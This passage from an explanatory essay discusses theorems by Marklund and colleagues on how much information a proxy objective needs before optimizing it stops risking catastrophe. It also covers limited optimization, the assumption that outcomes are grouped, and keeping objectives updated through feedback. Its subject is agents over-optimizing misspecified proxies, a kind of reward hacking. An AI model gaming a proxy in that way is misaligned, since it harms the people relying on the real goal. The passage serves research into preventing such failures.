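The size of the requirement depends on assumptions that nobody has tested. The theorem treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about whether another is. A second version allows groups of outcomes with the same value, and p becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. If people's values divide possible futures into a few broad groups, such as all those in which the grid keeps running, p could be close to 1 and the requirement could shrink to a few bits. Marklund and colleagues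 expect the requirement to stay enormous, but their argument assumes that all the outcomes in a group are possible or impossible together.

They also prove that limited optimization can help. Under mild conditions, however little information the proxy contains, some choice of proxy and amount of optimization beats doing nothing useful. The proof doesn't show how to find that amount, which a developer setting a divergence budget already has to do.

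The theorems cover only objectives fixed before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues note that a developer could instead keep updating the objective by giving the agent feedback on its actions and letting it ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Defenders of trial and error propose something similar. Marklund and colleagues leave open when this would avert catastrophe, and whether their results apply to systems that developers stop training early and then release unchanged, since such systems don't explicitly optimize an objective once in use.
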